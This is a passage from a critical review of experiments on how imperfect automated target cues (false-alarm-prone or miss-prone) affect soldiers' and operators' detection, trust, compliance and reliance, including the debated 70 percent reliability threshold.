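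Yeh and Wickens later found that people detected more unexpected targets when cues were 75 percent reliable. Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't show which is right. If cues hold attention, less trusted cues should hold it less. If people stop searching when they find the marked target, they should search longer when they doubt the cue.

Eye tracking would have shown whether people looked at the devices they missed. The 1998 experiment tracked only the head, and the researchers point out that a target could pass through the middle of the glasses while the eyes were turned elsewhere. They counted how often ordinary targets came into view before people found them. A similar count for the missed devices would have shown how often people turned towards one and still reported the tank. Letting participants report several objects in each scene would have tested early stopping more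 directly.

How the display should be designed depends on why observers miss uncued targets. If they stop searching too soon, the display could prompt them to continue after they confirm a cued target. If the cue prevents them from noticing what is nearby, changing the cue may help more than a prompt.

People might also have ignored the device because they had little reason to expect it. Rare targets are easy to miss with or without cues, which could explain why people found only 72 percent of devices even near uncued soldiers, compared with 98 percent of ordinary targets. But if devices were equally common near tanks and soldiers, their rarity can't explain why people found fewer of them near tanks.

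The 1998 report leaves some doubt about whether the two kinds of scene were equally common. In their discussion, Yeh and colleagues give an overall detection rate of 67 percent for the device, but an equal mixture would give 62 or 63 percent. The 67 percent figure would be right if about three-quarters of the devices had stood near soldiers, which would have given participants a reason to look harder there. The figure may also be a mistake, since each block of 20 scenes held two devices and the natural arrangement would have been one in each kind of scene.

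With an equal split, each block would have held six tanks on their own and one with a device nearby. An observer who found a tank therefore had a one-in-seven chance of a device being close by. Ignoring that chance isn't obviously reasonable when the instructions put the device first. But extra looks took time and were usually fruitless, and the instructions about priority didn't specify how many seconds of searching a device was worth.

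Warden and colleagues offer another explanation for the missed targets across the series, "overlay clutter", in which symbols laid over the scene make small uncued objects harder to see. This probably contributed, but it doesn't easily explain the 1998 difference, because the heading scale and the moving bar were displayed with or without a cue, and the cue added only an arrow or a lock-on symbol. The device was also deliberately conspicuous.

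### What sixteen people can show

The 1998 experiment had 16 participants, but the small sample is less of a problem because each person searched for devices near both tanks and soldiers and could be compared with himself. Each had at least 20 devices to find. The difference of 19 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.002), with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test, of roughly 8 to 30 points. The direction of the difference is therefore fairly certain for these scenes, but its size is not. A larger sample would not have separated the effect of the cue from the effect of the tank.

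Comparisons between groups are much weaker. Half of the 1998 participants saw "world-referenced" symbols, which moved with the terrain so that the lock-on symbol sat on the target. The others saw symbols at a fixed place on the display. Yeh and colleagues report that the world-referenced group found 17 percent more devices, and suggest that the symbols helped people attend to the outside world. But the difference was barely significant for scenes with soldiers (p = 0.05) and not significant for scenes with tanks. With eight people in each group and dozens of statistical tests in the report, chance could easily have produced it.

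The same caution applies to the finding that active control did not directly affect trust. With eight people steering and eight watching, a standard comparison would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In 1998, soldiers and civilians showed the same general pattern of results, although soldiers remembered target positions better and civilians found cued targets faster. The soldiers had learned to search in front of hills before searching valleys, where an enemy would be at a disadvantage, but the researchers had not placed the targets according to military tactics. Training might help more when enemy positions follow a pattern that soldiers know.

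## Tank gunners given false or missing alerts, 2007 to 2008

In the mid-2000s the US Army was planning a tank with a crew of three and a ground robot, but no dedicated robot operator. In an Army workload model, the gunner had more spare capacity than the commander or the driver, but sometimes stopped looking for targets in order to deal with the robot, which could be disastrous for a real crew.

Joyner (2006) used a simulator to compare gunnery alone with gunnery combined with a robotics task. Jessie Chen, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* that the gunner's target detection dropped by about 30 percent when the robotics task was added. Chen and Peter Terrence, of the University of Central Florida, then ran two experiments with cues. The cues were always right in the first experiment and often wrong or missing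 in the second.

### One gunner with three jobs

Participants sat at two screens. One showed the view from a tank that travelled a fixed 4.3-kilometre route in about 15 minutes, passing ten armed enemy soldiers and ten unarmed civilians. Participants had to shoot the soldiers and report the civilians aloud. They saw only part of the surroundings at a time and turned the view with a joystick.

They used the other screen to control a robot elsewhere and look for more targets. Every 33 seconds a recorded voice also gave them a short problem, such as working out the enemy's direction from the robot or remembering radio call signs.

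The cues marked only the soldiers, whom Chen calls hostile targets. Participants had to find the civilians (the "neutral" targets) unaided. Participants wore a belt with eight small vibrating devices, and the one that buzzed showed the soldier's direction to the nearest 45 degrees. A buzz above the navel meant that the soldier should be in view. Chen and Terrence chose vibration because the participants' eyes were already busy. In some runs, an icon beside a small diagram of the tank in the corner of the gunner's screen showed the same direction.

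### Reliable cues and overlooked civilians

Twenty students took part in the first experiment, which the researchers reported in 2007. Each completed six runs, three for each of two robot tasks. The three runs were without cues, with the belt, and with the belt and icon. Students drove the robot by joystick in one task, while in the other it drove itself and they watched its video and checked its still pictures.

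With cues, participants found more than 84 percent of the soldiers, far more than without cues (p < 0.001). The cues also helped them find more targets with the robot they were driving and do better on the spoken problems, although neither task had cues of its own. Participants also rated their workload lower when they had cues.

But with cues, they found only 28 percent of the civilians, compared with 45 percent without. That is 1.7 fewer civilians per run, a highly significant difference. The comparison is good because the same people worked both with and without cues.

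The second job helps to explain the loss. Without cues, a gunner has to keep turning the view to look for soldiers, and he comes across civilians as he does so. With reliable cues, he can work on the robot until the belt buzzes, turn to the soldier, shoot and go back to the robot, so he sees less of whatever the system doesn't mark. If gunnery had been his only job, he might have used the spare time to search the rest of the scene.

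The gunner may have been looking at the other screen, which differs from attentional tunnelling. One result supports this explanation, since participants found the fewest civilians with the belt alone and significantly more with both the belt and the icon. The icon was on the gunner's screen, so anyone who glanced at it also had the outside view in front of him. But Chen and Terrence did not track eye movements, and some participants may have been watching the gunner's screen while attending only to the cued direction.

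Chen describes the loss as over-reliance on the cues, which is debatable because the cues were always right about soldiers and gave no information about civilians. A gunner who looked away between buzzes missed no soldiers as a result and did better at his other work. Whether that was a bad trade depends on how much an overlooked civilian matters compared with a target the robot finds, and Chen doesn't say how participants were supposed to weigh the two.

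### Two accounts of what false alarms and misses do

Gunners can safely look away only if the system is reliable, and researchers already disagreed about what happens when it isn't. On Joachim Meyer's account, compliance with alerts should depend on how often they are correct, and reliance on the system's silence on how often there is really no target when it is silent. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should do the opposite.

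The two errors should therefore affect different jobs. If the system often gives false alarms, the gunner will respond slowly or not at all to some alerts, but can still concentrate on the robot when there are no alerts. If it often misses soldiers, he will answer every alert but has to keep checking the gunner's screen for the ones it missed, so his work with the robot should suffer.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues measured where people looked and found support for this account. Participants flew a simulated drone and searched the ground below it. One group had no aid for detecting faults in the aircraft, another had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60 percent reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses.

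*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, found that false alarms hurt performance on the aided task more than misses did. They hurt performance on the other task at least as much as misses did. The researchers concluded that misses reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. They suggested that false alarms lower trust in the whole system. Someone who has responded to several false alarms may start checking for themselves even when the system is quiet.

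### Two systems, each right 12 times in 20

Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, examined this dispute in the gunner's job. They recruited 24 students from the University of Central Florida, 20 men and 4 women, aged 18 to 34. Twelve used a system prone to false alarms and twelve used one prone to misses. Both groups had the belt and the icon. The researchers told the participants that the cues were unreliable.

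| | Soldier present, alert | Soldier present, no alert | No soldier, alert | No soldier, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Miss-prone | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The false-alarm-prone system had a hit rate of 100 percent and a false alarm rate of 80 percent. The miss-prone system had a hit rate of 20 percent and no false alarms. Both were right in 12 of 20 cases, which the researchers call 60 percent reliability. They chose a figure below 70 percent, a common rule-of-thumb minimum for useful automation, hoping that any effects would be easier to see.

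The first system was correct in 10 of its 18 alerts and whenever it stayed silent, while the second was correct in all its alerts but in only 10 of its 18 silences. This contrast makes the two systems well suited to testing Meyer's account, although the number of silences depends partly on how they are counted. A 15-minute drive has no natural number of moments when the system correctly does nothing, and counting more of them would have raised the reliability of both systems.

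Each participant did three runs, one for each robot task. The researchers had added an easier task, in which participants only watched the robot's video and called out targets. Participants rated their workload at 61 out of 100 when watching video, 70 when checking the robot's pictures and 78 when driving it. The table gives the percentage of targets participants found. FA stands for the false-alarm-prone system and M for the miss-prone one.

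| Robot task | Soldiers, FA | Soldiers, M | Civilians, FA | Civilians, M | Robot's targets, FA | Robot's targets, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 78 | 61 | 33 | 58 | 91 | 91 |
| Checking pictures | 55 | 53 | 44 | 47 | 64 | 74 |
| Driving | 64 | 50 | 32 | 41 | 77 | 64 |
| Average | 66 | 55 | 36 | 49 | 77 | 76 |

On average, participants with the false-alarm-prone system found more soldiers and fewer civilians. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the difference for civilians came close (p of about 0.08). With twelve people in each group, a standard test would reliably detect only a difference of at least roughly 30 percentage points on a single run, so these results can't show that the two systems were equally good.

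The false-alarm-prone system cued every soldier, but its users still missed about a third of them, and each miss was therefore a rejected true cue. Participants in the first experiment, who had perfect cues, missed fewer than one in six. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in their participants, training schedule and one of the robot tasks, but it suggests that false cues lead people to miss real targets that the system has marked.

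Chen and Terrence attribute such misses to lower compliance, and some participants may well have ignored alerts. Others may have looked and seen nobody, because the cue gave only a rough direction and a distant soldier could be hard to spot. A gunner who sees nothing keeps looking if the system is never wrong, but if nearly half of its alerts are false, he can reasonably decide that this one is false and return to the robot.

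The miss-prone system cued only two of the ten soldiers in each run, and its users found five or six of the ten. Even if they always found both cued soldiers, they found at least 43 percent of the uncued ones. The uncued soldiers they missed were omission errors, but this experiment had no run without cues, so it can't show how many of those errors the system caused.

The study also does not measure commission errors. The false-alarm-prone system produced eight false alerts per run, but Chen and Terrence do not report what participants did after them or how often anyone shot a civilian. Participants may have had few chances to accept a false target, because an alert pointed to a 45-degree sector, which could be empty, rather than to an object. A false alert that puts a box around a rock is more likely to tempt a gunner to shoot.

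### Who did worse with which system

Before the runs, participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about attentional control, the ability to focus on one thing and switch to another. One item asked how often they found it easy to alternate between two tasks. Chen and Terrence split them at the median score into high and low groups. The groups found the following percentages of soldiers, averaged over the three runs.

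| Self-rated attentional control | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 62 |
| Low | 73 | 50 |

The difference between the systems depended on the group, a statistically significant interaction (p of about 0.015). Chen and Terrence conclude that false alarms did more harm to people who rated their control high, and misses did more harm to those who rated it low. For soldiers, the averages show only the effect of misses on the low group. The high group did about equally well with either system, as Chen acknowledges in her later account.

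The evidence for the first half comes from the other tasks. The high group found more of the robot's targets with the miss-prone system, while the low group found more with the false-alarm-prone one, an interaction that was barely significant (p of about 0.04). The high group also found more civilians with the miss-prone system, while the low group found about the same number with either. Chen and Terrence report this second interaction as significant at the 0.05 level, but their test value, F(1,16) = 3.602, corresponds to a p of about 0.08.

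They suggest that people who find it hard to juggle tasks rely on the alerts to know when to switch. This worked well enough with the false-alarm-prone system, because answering every alert led them to every soldier, but with the miss-prone system they waited for alerts that mostly never came. People who were confident about switching relied on their own checks. This helped when the system missed soldiers, but they made less use of the alerts when the system marked every soldier.

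The effect of workload seems to fit the idea that one group trusted the system more. In the low group with the miss-prone system, detection of soldiers fell from 60 percent when participants only watched the robot's video to 40 percent when they drove it. The high group stayed at 62 to 64 percent. But the low group had only seven people and the high group five, and the difference between them was not significant. The two groups also reported similar levels of trust in the system, which doesn't support that idea.

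The main result has a more serious problem. Chen and Terrence also divided the 24 participants into two levels of spatial ability, measured with tests such as comparing rotated cubes. Combined with the two systems and two levels of attentional control, this made eight groups, two of which had only one person each. One of these two people had low attentional control and high spatial ability, used the false-alarm-prone system, and found every soldier in all three runs. The other scored high on both measures, used the miss-prone system, and found 80 to 90 percent of the soldiers.

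Both of these participants fit the claimed pattern. In the plain averages, the difference between the systems is 25 percentage points more favourable to the false-alarm-prone one in the low group than in the high group. Without these two, that gap shrinks to 13 points.

The published test probably gave a single participant in one cell as much weight as the four or five in the next, because its degrees of freedom match an analysis of all eight cells, and such an analysis normally weights cells equally. Equal weighting stops differences in spatial ability from distorting the comparison, but one person's score is a poor estimate for a whole category. With equal weights, the low group's score with the false-alarm-prone system rises from 73 to 83 percent, which may be why Chen and Terrence say that these participants did about as well as people with perfect cues.

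The worse kind of error could plausibly depend on the person, but this is weak evidence that it does. An army couldn't use this questionnaire to choose gunners or to set a detector's threshold for each of them.

Spatial ability may matter too. With the false-alarm-prone system, the six people who did better on the spatial tests found 75 percent of the soldiers, and the other six found 57 percent. With the miss-prone system, the two groups found 56 and 54 percent. Chen suggests that the false-alarm-prone system demanded more visual scanning. It also gave 18 directions per run, compared with two from the miss-prone system, so the ability to turn a buzz on the waist into a direction had more chances to help.

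### Which account the gunnery data fit

Chen and Terrence argue that the high group behaved as Meyer's account predicts, because its members ignored some alerts when the system was prone to false alarms and searched for targets themselves when it was prone to misses. They also say the group's results agree with Dixon and colleagues, because false alarms did more harm overall. Both claims can be true of total performance, but they conflict on whether false alarms reduce reliance.

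The number of civilians found comes closest to measuring reliance, because it reflects how much people watched the scene without being told to. If false alarms do not reduce reliance, users of the false-alarm-prone system should have found fewer civilians than users of the miss-prone one, and they did, by 36 to 49 percent. But in the two harder robot tasks, users of the false-alarm-prone system found 38 percent, compared with 28 percent for people with perfect cues in the first experiment. False alarms may have reduced their reliance too, as Dixon and colleagues would expect, or 18 alerts may have brought them back to the gunner's screen more often than ten did, and they noticed civilians while looking at it.

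The results from the robot tasks are no clearer. Participants driving the robot found significantly more of its targets with the false-alarm-prone system, which fits Meyer's account. When they checked pictures, they found fewer with that system, but the difference was not significant. When they only watched video, there was no difference.

People with either unreliable system did worse on the spoken problems than people in the first experiment had done with perfect cues. False alarms apparently harmed a task unrelated to the alerts, which seems to favour Dixon and colleagues, although checking eight false alerts takes time and attention even from someone who still trusts the system completely when it gives no alert.

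The results slightly favour separate effects, mainly because of the civilians, but another group of 24 people could easily have produced different results. A better test would record whether the gunner turned towards each alert and how often he looked at the scene when there was no alert.

### Errors that are equally easy to notice

People usually notice false alarms more easily than misses. If a gunner turns towards an alert and finds nobody there, he knows the system was wrong, but if the system fails to mark a soldier and he doesn't see the soldier either, he may never find out. The broader damage that Dixon and colleagues found from false alarms might therefore arise only because they are easier to notice.

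Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, addressed this by making the two errors equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones using an aid that warned of collisions. In the presentation *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, lists four versions of the aid. One was perfect and three were 70 percent reliable, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses.

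Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, and reliance was lower. Meyer's account predicts this pattern, which counts against the view that false alarms harm reliance as much as misses do. False alarms may still have reduced reliance by a smaller amount, which would support part of what Dixon and colleagues claimed. Testing this requires comparing reliance on the false-alarm-prone aid with reliance on the perfect one.

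Yamani defines compliance as agreement with the aid when it gives a signal, and reliance as agreement when it gives none. Someone who ignored the aid and always judged correctly would agree with every signal from an aid that only missed targets, but would reject the false signals from one that gave false alarms. If the rates include the aid's mistakes, some of the difference between the two kinds of aid could come from people judging well for themselves. However, Yamani reports that trust helped explain the effect of errors on compliance, though not on reliance, so good judgment is unlikely to be the whole explanation for compliance.

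Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. Participants in Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, monitored two drones at once. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. If gunners react the same way, a robot that often reports false targets could make them less willing to act on good cues from the tank's own sensors.

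## Searching for tanks with cues of 25 to 100 percent reliability, 2018

Chen and Terrence tested unreliable cues at only one level of reliability and without an unaided run, so their results can't show how reliable cues must be to be worth having. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) took up that question in a later study for the US Army's night vision laboratory, *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, which compared six levels of reliability with unaided search.

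The researchers analysed results from 140 people, 83 of them students at George Mason University and 57 of them online workers who earned $3 each. Participants looked at still pictures of grassland on a computer screen and clicked on every tank they could find. They had no time limit but were asked to be fast and accurate. The cue was a small picture of a tank above the suspected target, so the task required no military training.

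The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two imperfect systems. The false-alarm-prone system put icons above every tank and above some houses. The miss-prone system put icons only above tanks, but left some tanks without one. After practising with very good and very poor icons, participants searched nine scenes without icons. They then searched 54 scenes with icons, in six blocks of nine, and rated each block's icons as a separate system.

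| Reliability | False-alarm-prone: tanks (all with icons) | False-alarm-prone: houses with icons | Miss-prone: tanks with icons | Miss-prone: tanks without icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| 40% | 14 | 22 | 14 | 22 |
| 55% | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 85% | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 100% | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Reliability is the share of icons that were on tanks in the false-alarm-prone condition, and the share of tanks that had icons in the miss-prone condition. The paper lists 27 mistakes at the 40 percent level, but that figure would have to be 22 for the total to be the stated 36.

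### Missed tanks that had icons

With false-alarm-prone icons, people missed more tanks than they did with no icons, and Monfort and colleagues report that even a small proportion of false icons caused this. Miss-prone icons never raised misses above the unaided level, even when three-quarters of the tanks had no icon. Overall, people with false-alarm-prone icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people with miss-prone ones, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank.

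Every tank in the false-alarm-prone condition had an icon, so the misses there are rejected true cues and not omission errors.

The scenes included clusters of buildings at 300, 500 and 700 metres. Participants missed the most tanks when the tanks were far away and the scene contained false icons, and they were more likely to accept a marked house as a target when it was far away.

Participants spent an average of 11.8 seconds on each scene. As reliability fell, people with miss-prone icons searched longer and reported more mental fatigue, while people with false-alarm-prone icons searched for less time. The researchers suggest that false icons overwhelmed people, who then "gave up" and clicked less carefully. The researchers acknowledge that soldiers in combat would be more motivated, but argue that soldiers also tire when they keep watch for long periods.

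Trust fell by about the same amount with either kind of mistake, and neither group ever trusted the icons more than their own ability. The researchers infer that people were partly unaware of the harm false icons did. But the trust questions were about the system, and by the researchers' count both systems were wrong equally often, so equal trust was fair. Asking participants how many tanks they thought they had missed would have tested the inference directly.

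### Fewer tanks as reliability fell

Houses marked with false icons replaced tanks, so the number of real tanks in a block fell from 36 to 9 as reliability fell from 100 to 25 percent. In the miss-prone condition, the number of tanks stayed at 36. The two conditions therefore differed in how common tanks were as well as in the kind of mistake, and the difference in tank numbers was greatest at 25 percent reliability.

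Less reliable icons meant fewer tanks and more marked houses, which undermines the finding about false alarms, because the researchers measured them as the share of clicks that were not on a tank. Suppose someone with 85 percent reliable icons finds 97 percent of the 30 tanks and accepts 10 percent of the 6 marked houses. About 2 percent of his clicks are wrong. With 25 percent reliable icons he becomes more cautious, finding 80 percent of the 9 tanks and accepting 5 percent of the 27 marked houses. Now about 16 percent of his clicks are wrong, although he is half as likely to accept a marked house.

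Monfort and colleagues conclude from the rising share of wrong clicks that false icons increased compliance, which they note contradicts earlier research in which people learned to ignore frequent false alarms. Their measure can't support that conclusion, and it also exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Over all six blocks, the false-alarm-prone condition had 134 tanks and the miss-prone condition had 216. If people in both groups had found every tank and made the same small number of wrong clicks, the share of wrong clicks would still have been about 1.6 times as high in the false-alarm-prone group.

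The evidence that people gave up has a similar weakness. At 25 percent reliability, a false-alarm-prone scene held one tank on average instead of four, so participants who found everything made three fewer clicks. They would have finished sooner and felt less tired even if they had searched just as hard. The number of icons cannot explain why performance got worse as reliability fell, because every false-alarm-prone block had 36 icons, including the one where all were correct.

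A change in response criterion may explain the missed tanks better than giving up. Like the gunners who got false alerts, someone unsure about a distant speck under an icon has good reason to dismiss it when three out of four icons are on houses. This would also explain why the harm was greatest at long range, since a nearby tank is recognisable however often the icons are wrong. The rarity of real tanks could also have added to the misses.

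Neither explanation would easily account for harm from false icons at 85 percent reliability, because that block still held 30 tanks and most of its icons were correct. But the claim of harm appears to come from a curve fitted across all six reliability levels rather than a direct comparison of that block with the unaided one. The blocks with few tanks helped determine the curve's slope, and therefore its height at 85 percent.

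Putting the same number of tanks in every block and varying only the number of marked houses would have avoided most of these problems. Changing the order of the blocks would also have helped, because the unaided scenes always came before the scenes with icons. Practice probably made the icons look somewhat more helpful than they were, although fatigue may have offset this.

The results still show that when most of the icons were false, people missed clearly marked tanks more often than they had missed tanks without icons. It is unclear how much of this came from the false icons themselves and how much from the scarcity of tanks. The radar experiment by Setter and colleagues makes it more plausible that the false icons caused some of the misses, because poor cues reduced detection there even with matched images.

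The result for miss-prone icons is more trustworthy because the number of tanks stayed the same, but it covers total misses, which can hide omission errors. A person who misses 10 percent of tanks without icons would miss an average of 3.6 out of 36. With 85 percent reliable icons, he might find all 30 marked tanks and miss 3 of the 6 unmarked ones. His total misses would fall, but his miss rate for unmarked tanks would rise from 10 to 50 percent.

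At 25 percent reliability, he could miss a much smaller share of the unmarked tanks, at most 13 percent of the 27, before his total rose above 3.6. The experiment is therefore reassuring about systems that mark few targets, but it leaves open whether people overlook the occasional target that a good system misses. The experiments by Yeh and colleagues suggest that they sometimes do. The tanks at Fort Belvoir's laboratory were also easy targets in one respect, because no trees or buildings partly hid them.

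### Where the 70 percent rule comes from

These results don't fit the best-known rule about imperfect aids, that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable is worse than none. Miss-prone icons did no measurable harm at 25 percent reliability, while false-alarm-prone ones were reportedly harmful well above 70 percent.

The rule comes from a review that Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon published in 2007. They collected 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly improved performance, negative if it significantly worsened it, and zero otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent. Above 70 percent, an aid was more likely to help than to harm.

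The US Federal Aviation Administration later wanted to know whether warnings of aircraft conflicts were accurate enough to show to more of its controllers. To find out, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the review using effect sizes instead of scores based on statistical significance. Such scores give more weight to a tiny effect in a large study than to a large effect in a small one. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and omitted several of the original studies because they had no suitable unaided condition.

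The crossing point was 65 percent, close to the original figure, but its confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much aids helped. The researchers found no dependable relation between how much an aid helped and either the share of targets it detected or the share of its alerts that were correct.

Only two of the 12 studies showed harm. Both came from the group that produced the drone simulation by Wickens and colleagues, and in both the participants did several tasks at once. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies there would be no crossing point to estimate. The evidence for a threshold below which aid does harm therefore comes almost entirely from people doing several tasks while flying simulated aircraft. Most of the people searching for targets in the other studies had no other task.

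Reliability did not predict the result even within one of those two studies, in which Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested two aids that were each 60 percent reliable. On the measures in the review, the false-alarm-prone aid lowered performance by more than two standard deviations. The miss-prone aid lowered it by one standard deviation on one measure and raised it slightly on another.

Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids for a simple task in which people decided whether a signal was present. Aids that were 85 or 96 percent reliable improved people's ability to tell signals from non-signals, but a 60 percent reliable one did not. This is weaker support for the rule than it seems, because a 60 percent aid has little to offer and can fail to help without doing any harm. If half of the cases are signals and the aid's threshold is neutral,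 its d′ is about 0.5. By the formula for combining independent judgments, a person with a d′ of 1.5 could reach only about 1.6 by using the aid perfectly.

### Systems that miss most targets

Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers on the tank study, had already found a clear exception to the rule. In an experiment on supervising several robotic vehicles, de Visser and Raja Parasuraman (2011) gave operators a system that missed as many as 70 percent of the targets, and the operators still did better than they did by hand. They reasoned that in a scene with many targets, each one the system finds leaves the operator with less to do.

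Monfort and colleagues point out that a miss-prone system with zero reliability marks nothing, so it is the same as having no system. As such a system becomes less reliable, performance should therefore return to the unaided level rather than fall below it. With a false-alarm-prone system, performance can fall below that level, because each additional false alarm gives the operator another object to check.

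This reasoning fails if operators stop searching for themselves and treat an unmarked area as clear, as they may when the system has been right for a long time or another job needs their attention. The tank searchers had no other job and had just practised with icons that marked only a quarter of the tanks.

### A real detector looking for armed people

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose where the mistakes would occur. Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, instead used the output of a neural network they had trained to tell armed people from unarmed ones. Each scene held 20 people, of whom none to three were armed. Red boxes marked people the network classified as armed, and blue boxes marked those it classified as unarmed. Observers reported how many armed people they had seen and then clicked on their positions.

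The 120 observers each completed two 20-minute sessions. Some had the detector in the first session only, some in the second only, some in both and some in neither, so the researchers could separate the effect of the detector from that of practice. The researchers analysed only the scenes with small figures, which were the hardest for both people and software.

Observers accepted fewer unarmed people as armed when they used the detector. The researchers had grouped observers by whether they found a larger or smaller share of the armed people than the detector did, and false alarms fell in both groups. Average d′ rose from 2.84 to 3.13 in the better group and from 2.42 to 2.62 in the weaker one, compared with 2.78 for the detector alone. These gains are only suggestive, because d′ did not change significantly in comparisons between separate groups in the second session.

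Deza and colleagues emphasise that only the better observers outperformed the detector. This is partly built into the analysis, since the paper defines the better observers as those who found more targets than the detector did. The weaker observers' result is more informative. Even with the detector's help, they did worse than if they had accepted every red box and nothing else. They also spent less time on each picture when the boxes were on. Both groups fell well short of the best possible combination of their own judgements and the detector's, which would be about 4.0 for the better group and 3.7 for the weaker one if the detector's errors and theirs were independent.

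The detector's average scores imply that it put red boxes on about 79 percent of the armed people and 2.5 percent of the unarmed ones. Each crowd of 20 had about one armed person, so roughly four in ten red boxes were false. By the measure used for the tank icons that were prone to false alarms, the detector was about 60 percent reliable, and Monfort and colleagues would predict that it did harm. It may have done better because observers could also use the blue boxes to dismiss unarmed people, whereas nothing in the tank scenes indicated that an object was only a house.

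Eye tracking in this experiment also provides evidence about attentional tunnelling. The rate at which observers missed armed people without ever looking at them did not change significantly when the boxes were on. Observers usually looked at an armed person by their third eye movement. But the researchers did not separate armed people with red boxes from those without, so quicker looks at marked people could have offset more frequent failures to look at the others. For the same reason, the results don't divide the remaining errors into omission and commission errors.

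### Why one threshold cannot hold for every task

A system can fall above or below 70 percent reliability depending on what is counted. The worst false-alarm-prone block in the tank study had 9 correct icons and 27 false ones, so it was 25 percent reliable. Each scene also contained six buildings or clusters of buildings without icons, 54 in all. Counting these as correct decisions raises reliability to 70 percent, and counting the 270 trees as well raises it to 92.5 percent. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aircraft warnings, which were comfortably above the threshold when they counted every time the system correctly gave no warning, and well below it when they counted none of them.

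A single percentage also combines two kinds of reliability that people respond to separately. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled the results of earlier experiments and found, as Meyer's account predicts, that compliance rose with the share of alarms that were true and reliance with the share of silences that were correct. In the tank study, the absence of an icon always meant there was no target in the false-alarm-prone group, while every icon marked a real target in the miss-prone group, so 55 percent reliability called for a different response in each.

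The benefit of cues also depends on the operator's task, so even a precise measure of the cues would not give a general threshold. An ideal operator would ignore useless cues and gain a little from any that were better than chance, so no level of reliability would make him worse off. Real operators lose time checking cues and sometimes trust them too much or too little. How much they lose depends on how quickly they can check a cue, how well they could search without it and what else they have to do.

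Some very poor cues do little damage because they are easy to check. In scenes with six targets, only about one in five marks from De Maio and Becker's least accurate system was on a target, a lower share than in the worst tank block. Yet the Apache aviators missed almost no targets, because hot vehicles stood out and they could dismiss a false mark with a single touch. When the software marked something that did not look like a vehicle, such as a rock, the mark did not make them more likely to accept it as a target.

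Cues should in principle help more at long range, where people find fewer targets on their own, but false cues are also harder to recognize at that distance. In the tank study, the second effect was stronger when the icons were prone to false alarms. The same icons could therefore help a soldier with nearby tanks in a scene while making him worse at finding distant ones.

Monfort and colleagues suggest that if a system is not reliable enough at long range, designers could have it mark only close targets and tell soldiers to search the distance themselves. That would remove the false cues that are hardest to check but leave the most difficult targets uncued. The marks in the foreground might also draw soldiers' attention away from the distance, as the experiments by Yeh and colleagues suggest.

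## Boxes, highlights, arrows and confidence displays

Monfort and colleagues varied how often their tank icons were wrong, but every icon looked the same. A designer who can't make the software more accurate can still change the display. The designer could replace the usual box with a glow, or use an arrow, a sound or a vibration to indicate the target's direction. The display can also show how certain the software is about each target.

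### Boxes and soft highlights

A mark less conspicuous than a bright box might cause less attentional tunnelling. Kneusel and Mozer (2017) found that people searched still images better with soft, blurred highlights than with hard-edged ones. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Aaron Gardony and colleagues at the US Army's Soldier Center tried both kinds of highlight in a moving scene.

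The analysis covered forty male soldiers, who each guarded an entry point in virtual reality. In each trial, a figure walked towards the guard among civilians. The figure's uniform had a friendly camouflage pattern, an enemy one or a blend of the two. The guard pressed one trigger to shoot and another to let the figure pass. He also had to report a civilian who appeared at a nearby window. Each soldier did 24 trials with yellow boxes, 24 with a yellow glow and 24 without cues. The cues marked the approaching figure, whether friend or enemy, and about a third of the civilians in the street.

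The cues had no clear effect on how often soldiers confused friend and enemy, or on how soon they first looked at the approaching figure. Soldiers reported 87.5 percent of the civilians at windows, and neither kind of cue reduced that percentage overall.

Cues had little room to improve performance in this task. The figure came from one of only four places, and soldiers looked at it within about a second on average. Friends and enemies had the same cue, so it did not help soldiers decide whether to shoot. The civilian at the window was also easy to notice, because he kept moving and appeared in about 80 percent of trials, always in one of four windows. Even when soldiers never looked directly at him, they reported him 72 percent of the time.

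The window task had about 650 usable trials in each condition, enough to detect a drop of five or six percentage points. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that boxes cause little attentional tunnelling when the other thing to notice is common and conspicuous. By contrast, the nuclear device that Yeh and colleagues' participants often missed appeared in only one scene in ten.

The experiment can't show whether people accept false cues, because soldiers were told to ignore marked civilians and the triggers applied only to the approaching figure. The false cues added clutter, but nobody could act on one.

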